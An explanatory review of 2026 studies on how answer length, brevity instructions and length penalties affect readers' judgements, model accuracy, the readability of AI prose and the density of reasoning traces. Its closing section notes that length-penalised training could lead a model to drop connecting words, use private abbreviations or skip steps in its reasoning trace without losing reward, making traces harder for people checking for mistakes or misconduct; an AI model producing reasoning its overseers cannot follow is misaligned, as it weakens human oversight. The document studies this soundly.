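People were more confident in answers that came with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them judge whether the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues compared each correct answer a person saw with each wrong one, and counted how often the person had given the correct one a higher probability of being right. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word ones, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two.

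The explanations also began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which the researchers assigned regardless of the model's real confidence. These phrases strongly affected people's judgements, so they probably pulled the scores towards 50%. The other 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and scored 59–60%. By the same measure, the models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%.

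The researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase about uncertainty happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An accurate phrase therefore seems to help readers more than a longer explanation does. However, it did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions, probably because they knew too little to correct the model.

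### Catching a wrong conclusion

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether response length affects how well people catch a model's mistakes. They adapted 15 questions from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, and GPT-5 wrote a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each. The researchers gave seven of the responses a wrong conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged. 24 people, most of them in jobs that involve analysis or decisions, judged whether each response was correct.

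The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right conclusion | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

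People accepted most of the wrong conclusions when the response was short or long, so they did worse than chance. They did best with medium-length responses, which Friedman and colleagues call a potential "sweet spot".

The evidence for a best length is weak, though. Each question had only one response, so the short, medium and long responses answered different questions. There were only seven wrong conclusions across the three groups, so one obvious contradiction in the medium group could account for much of its lead. The statistical model accounts for differences in question difficulty, but with so few questions it cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The intervals for wrong conclusions also overlap.

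The results also provide little evidence about very long answers, since 150 words is brief for a chatbot. Participants could have found every error by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning. Some did, but others trusted the conclusion anyway, which suggests that the layout of an answer may matter as much as its length.

### Does asking for a short answer cause errors?

A short answer may help the reader less if the model makes more errors when it has to be brief. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the company Giskard. *Phare* tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Some of the questions came from satirical or false stories. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. A good answer would say that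 there was no such plan. The sample bad answer describes a secret agreement between France and Italy.

Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models either neutral instructions or instructions to be concise, with several wordings of each. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Asking for concise answers significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that short answers can leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim.

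Brevity harms accuracy more than usual on questions like these, because a model can accept the false premise in one word by naming a country but needs at least a sentence to correct it. A question with a sound premise, such as what the capital of France is, doesn't have this problem. The result is therefore a good reason not to impose a strict word limit when a question may rest on a mistake, but it doesn't show that short answers are generally less accurate.

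*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that shorter answers can be more truthful. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, asking the model to reason briefly, with a limit of 64 tokens, raised its score from 61% to 75% and cut the average response from 554 characters to 245. The prompt changed both the reasoning and the length, so the shorter length may not have caused the gain. If a little reasoning makes up for a short answer, a reasoning model should have an advantage, because it can examine a false premise in its trace before writing a one-sentence answer.

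An instruction to be brief also shortens some models' answers much more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' responses by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' responses by only 15%. Some models in Phare may therefore have seemed unaffected because they barely shortened their answers.

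Measuring the errors is also difficult. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studies systems that answer from documents they look up. For 50 questions, the researchers asked for one short sentence, an answer with no stated length, or a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 then scored how faithful each answer was to the documents. The short answers scored highest, but after a statistical adjustment for length they scored 0.71 and the detailed ones 0.82.

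The original scores are closer than the adjusted ones to what a user would get. As with AlpacaEval's length adjustment, the adjusted scores do not show what happens when someone asks for a shorter answer.

Checks of this kind can also count true statements as errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that automatic labels meant to mark hallucinations, or made-up content, flagged 52.9% of factually correct answers. When the researchers removed the elaborations from the answers, the figure fell to 23.2%. A longer answer contains more statements that are absent from the checker's reference text, even if all of them are true. Comparisons that use these labels will therefore tend to overstate the accuracy of short answers relative to long ones.

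### Shorter answers can be denser

When a model shortens an answer, it may cut words faster than it cuts content. *Just the Facts* (2026) used AI conversations to try to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Asking the model to be as short as possible while staying persuasive cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588. The number of separate claims fell proportionally less, from 26.2 to 17.7, so readers got about 3.0 claims per 100 words instead of 2.1.

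Readers who know the subject may welcome a shorter answer, but beginners may need the connecting explanation it leaves out.

### Signs of difficulty in 84,000 conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in ordinary use. They analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance or health from July to October 2025, which American users had agreed to share for payment. About 97% of the conversations were with ChatGPT and the rest were with Gemini.

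The researchers used two signs that a reply had not worked. One was a repeated request, which software identified by comparing each prompt with the user's earlier ones. The other was a request for clarification, such as "I don't get your answer". The researchers then tested which features of the model's earlier replies predicted these signs, adjusting for the topic, the user's goal and the choice of chatbot.

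Longer replies were associated with slightly fewer repeated requests in both subjects. Each extra word multiplied the odds of a repeat by about 0.997, which compounds to about 26% lower odds over 100 extra words. Length alone did not predict requests for clarification in the finance conversations.

The effect of length also depended on other features of the reply:

- In short replies, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests. This advantage shrank as replies got longer, and in finance it disappeared at about 600 words. The pattern held in both subjects.
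- In finance, longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification when the text was light on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). When it was dense with them, longer replies went with more.
- Also in finance, long replies with short words and sentences went with more requests for clarification. A standard readability formula rates such text as easy, but it ignores how many ideas the reader has to connect.

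Only the vocabulary result appeared in both subjects, so it is the most reliable of the three. Formatting had no consistent effect. More headings, lists and bold text were associated with more repeated requests in both subjects, but with fewer clarification requests in health.

The user's goal often mattered more. In finance, the odds that a user asked for clarification were about 2.6 times as high when they were trying to learn about a subject, and about 25% lower when they wanted a simple fact. Wang and colleagues propose that readers have a "complexity budget" and can handle a reply that is demanding in one way if it is easy in others. They present this as an interpretation because they did not measure readers' mental effort.

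The study is observational, so it can't show that changing a reply would change what users do. Questions that get longer replies may also differ in difficulty from those that get shorter ones, even after the adjustments. A user may repeat a request to get another draft, not because the first was confusing. The signs also miss people who give up and people who misunderstand a reply without realising it. The second group may matter most when the reply concerns a loan or a medicine.

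### Why AI writing can be hard to follow

An answer of moderate length can still be tiring to read if its sentences are awkward. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measured features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. The table gives examples, mostly from models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it may slow the reader |
|---|---|---|
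| Rare word sequences | "reader-patience budget" | The next word is hard to predict |
| Long gaps between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you" | The reader has to remember the subject until the verb arrives |
| Relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun describes which |
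| Nouns as verbs | "calendar it" | The word has an unexpected role |
| Objects or ideas doing what people or animals do | "this asymmetry bites" | The verb does not fit its subject |

The researchers measured rare word sequences in two ways, which makes seven measures of difficulty in all. For comparison, they also counted relative clauses that did include "that".

The study collected text from nine frontier and near-frontier models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model held ten casual conversations with a simulated user, worked on five programming projects and wrote 70 essays. Five smaller Llama and Olmo models did some of the same tasks. The analysis covered only text addressed to the user, not reasoning traces.

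All nine larger models used rare word sequences, and paired inanimate subjects with verbs that suit living things, more often than human writers did. In conversation, most of the models also placed related words further apart and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

The human comparisons have weaknesses. Those for rare word sequences and inanimate subjects use only essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. The essays had earned high marks, but adults' essays might also contain more unusual word combinations. The human text for conversation was film and television subtitles, which are written to be spoken aloud.

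In a second comparison, which kept the meaning roughly the same, the researchers used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, then checked which features had become less common. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it on your calendar", the model could have used a more ordinary phrase with the same meaning. The larger models' original text had more rare word sequences than the translated version in nearly every case. It also generally had more nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that", but fewer relative clauses with "that". This suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

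The translation software alone doesn't explain the result, because it changed the Llama models' text much less. It does favour common phrasing, so it would probably also make distinctive human writing plainer. Among the Olmo models, the changes were smallest for the base model, larger for Olmo Instruct and largest for Olmo Think, where they were about as large as for the frontier models. The differences were smaller in essays than in conversations and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression.

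Developers can evidently reduce these features, intentionally or not. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). In eight of them, the 95% intervals did not overlap. The comparison used only ten conversations and five coding sessions per model, so individual differences are uncertain, but the overall direction is clear.

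Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the text, so they did not measure comprehension directly and cannot say how much slower or less accurate readers would be. Some of the features are also common in good writing. For example, "the job you hate" is clear, and adding "that" would hardly help.

### How a length penalty changes grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that the difficult style comes from training that rewards correct results in few tokens and gives no reward for being understood. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, and its reward was

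reward = 1 if the sentence was correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens.

The model could express most of the events in two ways that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", or "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife". Both versions counted as correct. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the penalty kept its intended strength.

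Some runs also had a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. In that case, theory predicts where training should end up:

log(probability of short version / probability of long version) = original value + λ × tokens saved / β.

Suppose the original model uses each version half the time, β is 0.04, and the short version is one token shorter. A λ of 0.01 would then raise the short version's share to 56%, and a λ of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. Without the drift penalty, nothing in the reward limits the shift.

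With the drift penalty, the model left out optional "that" gradually more often as λ increased. Without the drift penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave it out more than 98% of the time in both constructions. With neither penalty, some runs ended up always leaving out "that" and others always including it. Human writers vary more by context and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

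The habit partly spread to constructions not in the training data. The model also began to leave out "that" in phrases such as "sure that the door was locked". Of four less similar constructions, only one shifted, and only without the drift penalty. In that case the model came to favour "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house".

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even if nobody instructs it to write tersely. Whether this happened in commercial models is another matter, for several reasons:

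- The penalty applied to the answer itself, and the answer was a single sentence. Commercial developers may penalise mainly the reasoning trace, and most do not publish their reward formulas.
- The experiment mostly tested optional words and word order. It did not show that a length penalty produces stacked nouns, unusual verbs or inanimate subjects.
- Training on checkable problems does not always favour brevity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer, so any pressure to compress would have to come from a length penalty, a token limit or some other part of training.
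- Demonstrations and preference training also shape style, and the Olmo models differ in those as well as in their training on checkable problems.

A stronger test would be to train one large model with and without a length penalty on the trace, then compare the final answers. Clark and colleagues say they could not feasibly study frontier models during training at scale.

### Shorter sentences in stories

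*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers some evidence about what readers like at the sentence level. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written each one. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model and the other did not. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

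Readers chose GPT-5's stories in 60–63% of votes and DeepSeek-R1's in 43%, but neither result was statistically significant. Readers were more likely to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than the other story's. Across the 60 pairs, the correlation between preference and the difference in average sentence length was −0.59.

GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, so readers might have liked GPT-5 for some other reason. But the correlation between sentence length and preference was almost as strong (−0.55) within the GPT pairs, so it does not come merely from comparing the two model families. Story length seems to have mattered less. DeepSeek-R1's stories were 95 words longer than DeepSeek-V3's, but length did not predict which readers preferred.

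The correlation may still be exaggerated. Sentence length was the strongest predictor among the features the researchers examined, and picking the strongest of several tends to overstate its effect. Pairs of readers agreed on the better story only 52% of the time, barely more than chance, so such a strong correlation is surprising and may be partly luck. The researchers also did not test whether rewriting stories with shorter sentences changed readers' preferences.

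A panel of language models judged the same stories and chose the reasoning model's in 59 of 60 pairs. The panel gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but this can't fully explain its choices, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length. The readers were divided over the reasoning model's style, so a developer who relied on the panel would have overestimated its appeal.

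### Dense reasoning traces

Making a reasoning trace denser can affect the model's accuracy. In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve 60 school mathematics problems in compact, symbolic notation. Accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. It fell to 8.3% when they instead interrupted the reasoning with a corrective phrase whenever its density strayed from a target. They conclude that the way a model spreads information across its steps is part of how it solves the problem, not just a matter of style.

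The drop to 50% is a difference of only six problems, so it could be chance. The drop to 8.3% is far too large to be chance, but interrupting a model in the middle of a step may do harm whatever the phrase is about.

Kalhan and colleagues also report that correct solutions have more even density in ordinarily fine-tuned models, but less even density in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their printed numbers do not support this contrast. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the difference in variance between correct and wrong solutions is positive in both cases (0.020 and 0.013), which by the paper's definition means the correct solutions were less even.

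People who check traces for mistakes or misconduct need to be able to follow them. A trace can lead to the right answer and still be hard to follow, as DeepSeek found when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages. Length penalties could make this problem worse. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the sentence at least had to contain certain phrases in the right roles, but a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem sets no such requirement for the trace. A model could therefore drop connecting words, use private abbreviations or leave out steps without losing reward.

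Penalizing text after the first correct answer discourages repeated checks, which let a reader see whether the model tested its result. But people are more likely to finish reading a 2,000-token trace than a 20,000-token one, and removing repetition can make the important steps easier to find.

These studies do not show which effect is larger, because Clark and colleagues left traces out of their analysis and Kalhan and colleagues measured only accuracy. A direct test would be to plant the same errors in traces from models trained with and without a length penalty, then measure how many errors people find and how long they take.
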